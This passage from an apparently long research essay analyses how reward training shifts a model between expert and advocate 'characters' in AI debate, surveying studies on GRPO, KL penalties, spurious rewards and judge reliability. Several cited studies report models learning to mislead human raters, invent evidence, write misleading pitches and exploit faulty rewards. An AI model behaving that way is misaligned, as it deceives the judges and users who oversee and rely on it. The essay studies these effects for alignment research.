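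GRPO also divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one expert answer scores 0.70 and seven advocate answers score 0.60, the expert's scaled advantage is about 2.6, the same as if the scores were 0.61 and 0.60. So when the judge always prefers one character by the same margin, the size of that margin doesn't matter. In very large groups, the scaling also helps rare characters, because the push on a character's log-odds becomes proportional to the square root of p × (1 − p), where p is the character's share of answers. A 10% character then rises about three times as fast as a 1% character, instead of nine times. In groups of eight, it still rises about eight times as fast, because most groups contain no answer by the 1% character.

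*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a formula for how many answers a group needs to come close to the push from a large group. To reach 95% of that push, the formula gives about 28 answers at a success rate of 10% and about 250 at 1%, but it underestimates the number needed when successes are rare. Developers typically use 8 or 16 by convention. Larger groups take more compute, and most of the extra answers would come from characters the model already often writes as.

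### Best-of-N and coverage

In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and a judge picks the best, which changes the answers people see without training the model. If the expert has a starting weight of 10% and the judge always prefers it, the chosen answer comes from the expert 57% of the time with best-of-8 and 81% with best-of-16. If the judge always prefers the advocate, an expert answer is chosen only when all N answers come from the expert, which happens once in 100 million groups of eight. Selection from a few samples can therefore reduce a character the judge disfavors much more than a KL penalty at β = 0.05, which leaves it at 1.5%.

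Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study what a base model needs for best-of-N to work. They assess a model's coverage by measuring how often a good answer is at least N times less probable under the model than under the distribution we want to sample from. They prove that best-of-N succeeds with about N samples if and only if this is rare. Training loss can be a poor guide to coverage. In their experiment on paths through graphs, the model's overall fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse.

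In the mixture, a character's starting weight limits how many extra samples are needed to find its answers. A model that writes as the expert 10% of the time gives every expert answer at least a tenth of the probability that the expert alone would. Drawing about ten times as many samples as the expert would need, or a few tens of times as many to be safe, is therefore enough to recover whatever the expert can do.

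A character needs enough weight on each question, though, and its average weight can conceal questions where it has very little. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging 1 ÷ (probability of a best answer) over questions. Suppose only expert answers count as best. If the expert has 10% on every question, the average is 10, and 22 samples are enough to include an expert answer 90% of the time. If the expert has 20% on half the questions and 0.1% on the other half, its average weight is still about 10%, but the coverage figure is about 500, and reaching the same 90% takes about 1,600 samples. A debate prompt that often elicits the expert on medicine but rarely on politics would resemble the second case.

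Reward training similarly depends on how likely the model is to produce the desired behaviour at the start. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) show, for a simplified model with one correct answer per question, that the number of scored answers needed grows in inverse proportion to the correct answer's starting probability. When the base model does no better than picking words at random, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in practice, models that almost never produced the desired behaviour at the start completely failed to learn it from occasional rewards.

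In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model, rewarding each step instead of only the finished answer removes the need for exponential resources in training. A debate judge who scores every speech would be closer to rewarding each step than one who gives a single verdict at the end. Scoring every speech might help a model learn something it rarely does, such as conceding a point and then rebuilding its case, if the judge rewards the concession when it happens.

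### Where the mixture model fails

The formula for single answers doesn't involve characters. Sorting answers into expert and advocate is a way of adding up their probabilities, and it becomes awkward when an answer mixes the two. If an answer opens like a referee's report and closes like a rally speech, the formula still determines its new probability, but which character's weight has gone up depends on how one labels the answer.

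Characters also change during training. The rule counts an answer as the expert's if the expert would have written it at the start of training, and training then favours the highest-scoring of those answers. If the judge gives caveated answers lower scores, the expert's weight can rise while the caveats disappear. A researcher who tracked only the expert's weight would miss this change.

A bigger problem is that characters share one network, so rewarding one answer changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) measures this by comparing the directions in which two answers would push the network's parameters. Among correct solutions to mathematics problems, those using the same method strongly reinforced each other, while those using different methods had little effect on each other or worked against each other. If expert and advocate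 answers behave like different methods, it is reasonable to treat them as separate characters. But an expert and an advocate discussing the same vaccine share vocabulary, facts and often conclusions, so rewarding one may make both more likely.

The network may also be unable to reach the formula's optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in that case, training with a small β tends toward whichever reachable model gets the highest reward, however far it is from the starting model. In the win-or-lose example, the optimum kept the expert at 11.5%, but a real network might drop the expert altogether.

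The formula assumes fixed rewards, but in debate training both players learn, so the solver's rewards change as training changes the critic's character weights. In an example with invented figures, an expert solver gets a reward of 0.70 whatever the critic does. An advocate solver gets 0.80 against an advocate critic, who misses its tricks, but 0.40 against an expert critic, who exposes them. If the critic is an expert 10% of the time, the advocate solver averages 0.76, and training at β = 0.05 lowers the expert solver's weight from 10% to 3%. If the critic is an expert half the time, the advocate solver averages 0.60, and the same training raises the expert solver's weight from 10% to 45%.

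*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which trains a generator against a model that checks its reasoning, notes that a KL penalty leaves every possible action with a nonzero probability at the optimum. In principle, then, neither model loses a character completely. But the formula doesn't keep that probability high enough to be useful. A character with a probability of one in 10^40 is still in the mixture, but no practical number of samples would produce it.

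## Does training favour the most common behaviour or the best rewarded one?

In the mixture model, a behaviour can become dominant because it is common at the start or because it earns more reward. To see which matters more in a real network, researchers need to know what text it learned from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on open mathematical text and sets of worked problems in known amounts, then rewarded the models for correct answers.

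Each set of worked problems has its own format. TinyGSM contains 12.3 million problems solved with short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solved with code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solved in prose. The researchers could therefore tell from an answer's format which set the model was imitating.

Reward training used PPO, a standard algorithm, on grade-school word problems. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. With every mixture, the models soon settled on one format, in the main runs within a single pass through the questions. Accuracy rose most while the models were switching to that format.

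| Model size (parameters) | Worked problems in the pretraining text | Winning format | Its share of answers at the start | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | Python functions, and tagged code repeated 4 times | Python functions | 28% (tagged code had 62%) | Yes |
| 150 million | Python functions, and tagged code repeated 8 times | Tagged code | Roughly 62% | No |
| 1 billion | Python functions, tagged code and prose | Prose | Lowest of the three | No |

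In the first run, training favoured the best rewarded behaviour over the most common one, and the Python functions gained more than the odds formula would predict. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a small β, the two kinds of correct answer should keep their starting ratio, so the Python functions would have needed to be right about 20 times as often as the tagged code to make up 90% of the combined total. A gap that large is unlikely. A better explanation is that the network did not treat each question separately, so rewarding a Python answer to one question made Python answers more likely on all the others.

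The second run is harder to explain, because doubling the tagged code in pretraining barely changed what the model wrote at the start but reversed the outcome. The starting weight therefore did not reflect everything the model had learned from the extra text. The model may have learned the tagged format more thoroughly, so its accuracy in that format improved faster during training. Zhao and colleagues call this run a failure because its final accuracy was lower than the first run's and fell further near the end. Another algorithm, GRPO, produced the same two winners, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

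If characters behave similarly, two models that both write as the advocate 60% of the time could respond differently to training with the same judge because one was pretrained on far more advocacy. Sampling their answers before that training would not reveal the difference.

In the third run, training favoured a format that was neither the most common nor the most accurate. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose, while the small one relied on simpler code. If so, the reward a behaviour can earn after some training matters more than the reward it earns at first.

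A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety under PPO. With a coefficient of 0.001, the small model trained on all three sets wrote only Python functions. At 0.01 it still wrote some prose answers and was about as accurate on a single try. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 tries held steady, but fell slightly under the weaker penalty. Removing the penalty gave much the same result as 0.001. With GRPO, even 0.01 did not prevent convergence on Python, so whether a given coefficient preserves a rare behaviour can depend on the algorithm.

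Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, in which they sampled 64 answers to each question, kept the correct ones and trained the model to imitate them. Each round started from the original model. The model shifted only mildly towards one format, but it was less accurate than with PPO.

Training also changed habits within the winning format. A model pretrained only on Python functions became more consistent about copying the question into a comment and about which quotation marks it used. These details don't affect whether an answer is right, but they were typical of the text the model was imitating.

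### Matching strategies to questions

The word problems in *Echo Chamber* were similar enough for one format to do well on nearly all of them. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) uses a task designed so that no single strategy does well on nearly all the problems. The task is arithmetic on eleven numbers, each written as a made-up symbol, and counting wraps around like the hours on a clock. In evaluation problems, the model gets a starting number and a list of steps, and has to find the result. In inversion problems, it gets the steps and the result, and has to find the starting number.

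A model can reason forward, applying the steps in order, or backward, undoing them from last to first. Forward reasoning suits evaluation problems. It can also solve inversion problems, but the model then has to carry an unknown *x* through every step and solve an equation at the end. Backward reasoning suits inversion problems better than evaluation problems.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to reason forward, backward or both ways, using 2,048 worked examples for each. In the "both" condition, each example showed a randomly chosen strategy. All three versions got about 80% of short problems right. The researchers then used GRPO to reward correct answers on longer problems.

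| Strategies taught | Accuracy on long problems before reward training (%) | After (%) | After, inversion only (%) | After, evaluation only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 24.5 | 50.8 | 96.0 | 11.6 |
| Forward | 57.0 | 58.3 | 11.0 | 99.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 |

The models with one strategy mastered the problems that suited it and made almost no progress on the others. The model with both strategies learned within about 40 training steps which one to use for each problem, and then kept getting better at carrying them out. When the researchers rewarded it only on short problems, it reached just 60% on the long ones, and most of that improvement came from choosing better between the strategies.

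Debate training might produce the kind of router that Marks and colleagues describe, with several characters and a rule for choosing which one writes. The model might write as the expert when the judge can check a claim and as the advocate when the judge can't. Or it might choose by role, writing as the advocate when it proposes answers and as the expert when it criticises them.

An average over questions would hide such a rule. Krishnamurthy and colleagues set the share of evaluation problems in the reward training to 50%, 75% and 90%, and the share of forward reasoning in the model's answers closely matched it each time. The model was applying the same rule throughout, but someone who counted only strategies would have concluded that training increasingly favoured forward reasoning. Similarly, a model that is an expert only on checkable questions would appear to be an expert 90% of the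 time if 90% of the test questions were checkable, and 10% of the time if 10% were. Researchers would need to report characters separately by role and type of question.

The conditions for learning such a rule were unusually good, though. The model started with equal amounts of both strategies, and the wording of each problem showed which one suited it. A debate prompt may give little sign of what the judge can check. The matching also depended on the training settings. With a learning rate five times as high, three of four runs ended at 51% to 54%, about what a model with only one strategy would score. These scores are consistent with a collapse onto a single strategy, but they don't show how the models reasoned.

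### Creating behaviour or reweighting it

Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw a new strategy emerge from reward training. Their models could go from chains of two linked problems to chains of three to five only if the worked examples had included chains of two. Models that had practised only separate problems made no progress on chains. Rare debate behaviour, such as conceding a point and then rebuilding the case, could likewise depend on earlier examples.

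Researchers disagree about whether reward training can produce behaviour that the starting model lacks. The main evidence that it only reweights existing behaviour comes from Yue and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a reward-trained model does better than its base model on the first try, but that the base model often catches up when both get many tries.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tests how rare a behaviour can be before training fails to make it common. The researchers rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. One model produced it 0.31% of the time before training and only 0.71% after. When they first used examples to raise that model's rate to about 8%, the same reward training raised it to 92.5%. A larger model went from 3.5% to 99.9% without the examples, and models that started at zero stayed at zero.

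Those rewards were all or nothing. A model that started at about 0.5% reached 10% with the all-or-nothing reward and nearly 50% with a reward for getting closer to the quotation. On a competition mathematics problem that the starting model solved 4% of the time, training raised the rate to 10% when only the final answer counted and to 92% when each correct step earned credit. Some of the solutions combined partial steps in ways that the researchers' worked solution did not.

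Scores from a debate judge would help a rare character in this way only if the intermediate steps also scored higher. If the judge rewards a full, honest correction but penalises a half-hearted one, the model could get stuck making no corrections.

The best evidence for new behaviour comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, for example by shortening "dff" to "b". They then used rewards to train it to reduce a long string to a single target letter within a length limit. The model could not finish hard problems one rule at a time, so it needed shortcuts that merged several steps.

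On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model found no solution in 1,024 tries. After reward training, it solved such problems reliably within 16 tries. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check the model's shortcuts, and most were valid. Training the model to copy its own successful answers worked less well, since these can contain invalid steps that happen to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failures, so steps that appear more often in failed answers become less likely.

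Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, simplified logic circuits. The model correctly applied one shortcut on seven of nine circuits, although training had neither demonstrated nor required the shortcut.

They also varied the pretraining text. The model developed the shortcuts when shortening steps often followed one another, but largely failed to when the same number of steps was more scattered. A corpus may likewise contain many admissions of error and many good arguments, but few documents in which someone admits an error and then repairs the argument. Replies to peer reviewers might then help train an honest debater more than their small share of the text suggests. This is an extrapolation from experiments on strings of letters, but researchers could test it.

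Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that much of the disagreement comes from comparing models with different starting points. Qu recommends measuring how often the model produces a complete solution before reward training, and how well it performs each component separately. If it does both well, training can amplify the solutions it already produces. If it knows the components but rarely combines them, it has to learn the combination, and reward can help only if some attempts succeed. If it lacks a component, it probably needs examples first.

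Qu tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding three to the first one. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but had seen no examples of the two combined, and none solved a single test problem in 64 tries. Reward training did not improve two of them. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48% because, according to its training logs, it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before reward training. A hundred examples of combined operations were enough for the other two to start solving problems, and reward training then raised one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, from 6% to 45%.

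This account fits the results of Abdulsalam and colleagues. Sixty per cent of their training problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time, so their model could earn reward from the beginning and build on it. Reward training can produce behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, as long as the model can first succeed at easier tasks that lead towards it. A debate judge would have to reward honest corrections in simple cases before the model could learn to make them in hard ones.

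In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) saw both amplification and discovery in the same models. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but also more often strengthened wrong moves the model already preferred.

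The wrong moves are surprising because the reward was exact. A wrong move ended the puzzle and earned nothing, so the model presumably learned to favour it from puzzles where a similar move was right. If so, even a perfect judge could strengthen a bad habit. For example, a model rewarded for confident answers to easy questions might become more confident on hard ones, where it is often wrong.

Pretraining also set much of the limit on what reward could achieve. Shen and colleagues found that the better a model predicted human games after pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after a given amount of reward training. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A smaller test in mathematics, with one model at 14 stages of pretraining, showed the same pattern.

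### Rewards unrelated to correctness

Reward training might amplify what a model already does even when the reward carries no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for a random half of its answers to mathematics problems. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

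Before training, the model reasoned in Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. Training increased the share of answers with code to over 90%, even with random rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models, which have different reasoning habits, mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

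Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. If the limit is 20%, a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a word at 90% would reach 100% before it hit the limit. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, but the limit holds back rare words more than common ones, so the common words become even more likely.

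*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this and blames contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. A later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word from their first 60%, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. Random rewards also helped much less on a competition held after Qwen's training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. But *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and that some other models improve too, and it considers the question open.

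*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) complicates all of these explanations. In its experiment, two versions of OLMo 2 trained on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards ended up with different results. The outcome must therefore depend partly on the model being trained, and not only on which answers happened to earn a reward.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the training questions. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, random rewards on 100 mathematics questions improved Qwen's mathematics, but on 10,000 varied chat prompts they helped little on one test and hurt performance on another. Random rewards on 100 mathematics questions made OLMo 3 more certain of its answers, but its score on grade-school problems fell from 86% to about 32%. The researchers think narrow training reinforces whatever the model already tends to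 do, which helped Qwen and hurt OLMo.

A debate judge's verdicts may be close to random on questions the judge can't follow. If these results extend to characters, training on such verdicts could strengthen whichever character the model already favours, even if the judge has no preference. Researchers could check this by training a second copy of the model on the same debates with shuffled verdicts. Any change that appears in both copies would not be due to the judge's preferences.

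### From solution formats to characters

The mathematics experiments show how strongly reward can select between behaviours, but they are poor evidence of which character would win a debate. With an answer key, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it is written as a Python function or a paragraph, so a format can become more common only by making correct answers more likely or as a side effect of training. A judge can also respond to how an answer is presented, and might prefer the advocate when both characters are right or even when only the expert is right.

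A judge can also make exploitable errors, and a model's habits affect whether it finds them. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce the answers that trigger an error can't exploit it. It also cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted exploiting a faulty reward even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did not. The advocate's starting weight could matter in the same way, because a model that often writes as an advocate produces more answers that might fool a judge.

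Formats are also easier to separate than characters. An answer that begins as a Python function nearly always stays one, but a debate speech can mix two characters, and rewarding the whole speech strengthens both. The result might be a blend, such as an advocate with an expert's tone, rather than one character taking over, as one format did in *Echo Chamber*.

Model size is another obstacle, because the preferred format changed between 150 million and 1 billion parameters on the same pretraining text, and leading models are far larger. A larger model might be better at earning reward through honest explanation, just as the billion-parameter model was better at earning it with prose, but it might also be better at persuasion.

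Researchers could adapt the design of *Echo Chamber* to study characters. They would pretrain several models on known amounts of advocacy and explanation about the same subjects, doubling the advocacy for some models and the explanation for others. They would then train one copy of each model with rewards from an answer key and another with rewards from a judge. Differences between the two copies of a model would show the judge's influence, and differences between models given the same reward would show how much the pretraining mix still mattered.

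## Does a judge's reward favour advocates or experts?

A judge, unlike an answer key, can reward an answer's style as well as its correctness. One can treat the judge's score as the sum of two parts:

score = points for being right + points for sounding convincing

The first part depends on what the judge can check. A judge who can tell right answers from wrong ones might give the right ones six extra points, while one who can't gives them none, even if the instructions ask for correctness. The second part rewards things like vivid examples, a confident tone and long lists of evidence. Pauli and colleagues point out that persuasive language is a style, and the argument behind it can be sound or unsound. The figures in this table are invented.

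| Writer | Points for sounding convincing | Total if being right earns 6 | Total if being right earns 3 | Total if the judge cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with the right answer, dry style | 4 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Expert with the right answer, vivid style, doubts included | 7 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Advocate for the right answer, doubts left out | 8 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Advocate for the wrong answer, with invented evidence | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

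When the judge rewards both persuasiveness and correctness, a persuasive character who argues for the truth scores highest. The dishonest advocate scores highest only if being right earns less than one point, which means the judge can hardly check whether an answer is right.

The dry expert beats the dishonest advocate only if being right earns more than five points. The vivid expert does better but still scores one point less than the honest-sided advocate in every column, because admitting doubts makes an answer less convincing and the judge doesn't notice what the advocate left out. A judge can therefore reliably reward true answers and still favour advocates over experts, and the margin matters when the KL penalty is weak.

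The dishonest advocate's nine points are the most debatable figure. That figure should be lower if the facts make the truth easier to argue for, or if an opponent exposes the invented evidence.

### Evidence that the truth is easier to defend

Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, means that an opponent's reply will reduce a dishonest advocate's reward. They also wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught lying. If lies are easier to refute than truths when both sides play optimally, the best debaters would never lie under this rule. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, relaxed the rule by letting judges decide how much a lie should count against a debater, so a debater caught lying could still win the vote.

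The best-known support for the claim comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which the debates were about stories hidden from the judge. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one.

| How the judge got help | Model judge correct (%) | Human judges correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
| One consultant, right half the time | 54 | 78 |
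| Two debaters | 76 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters and rated them with the Elo system used in chess. Debaters won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When a single consultant argued without an opponent, selecting for more persuasive arguments helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. This suggests that whether more persuasive arguments help the judge find the right answer depends on whether there is an opponent.

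The model that judged the consultant was unusually gullible, though. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that it accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge that did this regardless of the truth would be right half the time, since half the consultants argued for the wrong answer, and the model judge's accuracy of 54% is close to that. Human judges learned much more from consultants. The models also dated from 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers did not train them to debate.

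In these stories, the text supports the right answer, and a program confirms that quotations are real. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by using questions with no answer key. For example, a scientist learns that the military will probably use her invention for mass destruction, and the debaters argue over whether she should keep working on it. The researchers asked four models for their views several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then judged the models' debates.

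All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended the view they had given earlier. If that view counts as a belief, sincere arguments won more often, which supports Irving and colleagues. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A developer who rewarded those three qualities separately, as some scoring rubrics do, might favour insincere arguments even though sincere ones win more debates.

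Another explanation for the wins is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose its usual side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. Chatbots tend to give similar answers to moral questions, so a debater who defended its own view was probably often defending the judge's view too. The debaters had also been given a description of a judge whose outlook clashed with theirs, while the real judge was told to be objective. Arguments written to please the fictional judge may not have persuaded the real one. Carro and colleagues' results show that debaters won more often when they defended their own views, but not that the judge detected sincerity.

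### Evidence that persuasion pays without the truth

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models with rewards meant to imitate human approval, then asked people to check the results. The models either answered questions about a passage of about 5,000 tokens or wrote programs. The raters had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

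| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judges' verdicts | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

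Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The models already made up evidence before training, but afterwards the made-up evidence was more relevant, and their arguments for wrong answers stopped contradicting themselves. Programs written by the trained models were harder to read and passed the few tests that raters wrote, even when they failed most of the full set. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more mistakes in judging them.

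When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often when they were wrong. What the judge fails to notice therefore seems to matter more than reward training itself. The reward model in the first row of the table learned from the verdicts of judges in Khan and colleagues' study, who could not read the story. Those conditions are close to the last column of the invented table, where being right earns no reward.

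However, the experiment may not represent normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, so the disagreement is over how strongly models respond to it.

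A judge tries to find the right answer, whereas a shopper or a voter only has to like the message. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over such audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different personalities, who each compared two messages, commented on them and chose one. The models then learned to imitate the winning messages and, in the version shown below, to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading content.

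| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version (%) | Misleading messages before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Misleading content increased in five of the six rows, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

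Most of the increases are small. El and Zou's headline 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. The 6.3% sales gain they report beside it comes from a different training method. Two results don't fit the idea that audiences reward deception: Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better, and Llama's posts won more readers while becoming more accurate. Training copies of the models on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from the audience's choices.

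Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product description to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain in appeal therefore extended beyond simulated shoppers, but these participants were choosing what to buy rather than checking facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied a similar case, conversations about politics in which they measured success by how far people changed their minds. Accuracy dropped under the instruction to use many facts, and more broadly, the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so differences between the listeners can't explain why prompts that produced more claims also changed more minds. But a prompt changes more than the number of claims, so the claims may not be the cause.

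Nobody rewarded correctness in these two studies, so they can't show what happens when a judge tries to. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They gave students 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and had GPT-4.5 discuss five of them with each student. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. On the last question, where the model always disagreed with the student, it persuaded the student 82% of the time when it defended a false answer and 76% when it defended a true one. The difference was not statistically significant.

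This test made it hard for true answers to win. The researchers had chosen questions that confused students, who got only 49% of them right. The student was also especially unsure about the last question, and there was no opponent. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true answers only when people were already very confident in their own answers. Someone who is guessing can't check an argument against what they know, so they have to go by how it sounds.

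Experience with the adviser helped students only if they learned the correct answers afterwards. With this feedback, they followed the adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they followed the bad adviser at least as often as the good one. A judge in debate training may never learn which of its verdicts were wrong, since debate is meant for questions without an answer key.

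### How able the judge has to be

A judge who can't check an answer alone may be able to check a criticism of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it, and a second copy of that model acted as critic. Neither was assigned an answer to defend, and the critic could agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the proposer.

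The researchers scored judges by averaging their F1 scores on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score poorly. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the problem themselves.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself without a critic (%) | With a critic (%) |
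|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The critic clearly helped the first three judges, though a simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair. The gains for the last two judges are too small to distinguish from zero. Those two checked less when they had a critic, and mostly summarised its output.

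Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions to explain the split. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's points as claims to check. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the other two, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one would be enough. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general threshold. How well the judge solves the problems without the critic does not explain the split, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles and gained a great deal, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing.

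The first condition is relative, so a stronger judge won't necessarily benefit more from debate. As judges improve, critics have to improve as well, or the judge would do just as well alone.

For the three pairs that benefited, the critic made the judge 7.3 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution, with little change in how often it rejected right ones. In the invented table, this would lower the dishonest advocate's total and leave the others about the same. The proposer's own defence helped judges recognise correct solutions but also made them more willing to approve wrong ones, as one would expect if part of the score were for sounding convincing.

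The successful judges' F1 scores ended up within three points of their critics' scores, so the judges may also have adopted many of the critics' mistakes. A solution persuasive enough to fool the critic would then probably fool the judge. The critic in this experiment was closer to a reviewer than to a debater who must object to everything. A critic that starts out as an advocate might be much less useful, because its objections would no longer indicate that something was wrong.

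### Evidence, replies, length and confidence

Being right earns more reward when the judge can check the evidence, and the stories used by Khan and colleagues had plenty of checkable evidence. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Michael says that DeepMind's tests did not find the same benefit from debate on questions without a hidden text. Part of the benefit with the stories may have come from debaters giving the judge information it lacked, rather than from exposing each other's bad arguments.

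A verified quotation can still mislead if it leaves out the next paragraph. Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage in front of them, but selective quotations still misled them. They had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about fifteen. An opponent who has read the whole passage can point to the missing paragraph, which the judge can then check in seconds.

However, the debaters have to reply in a fair order. When Carro and colleagues let debaters speak in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker by a wide margin in nearly every pairing, even though the models alternated who went first. The second speaker can answer every point and has the last word. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time. They also showed each debate to the model judge in both orders, in case it preferred whichever argument came first.

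More replies don't necessarily help. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs that gained, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The experiments measured only the judge's verdicts, so the later speeches might still matter in training, where a debater can learn to prepare for them.

When speeches have no length limit, whoever can produce the most claims has an advantage, and an advocate who is willing to invent some can produce more. Khan and colleagues therefore limited debaters to 150 words per speech and consultants to 300, so that two debaters together had the same limit as one consultant. A limit stops a debater from winning by volume, but it also means that caveats leave less room for the argument. An expert who uses 40 words to describe the weaknesses of a magnesium trial has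 110 left, while an advocate can use all 150 to argue.

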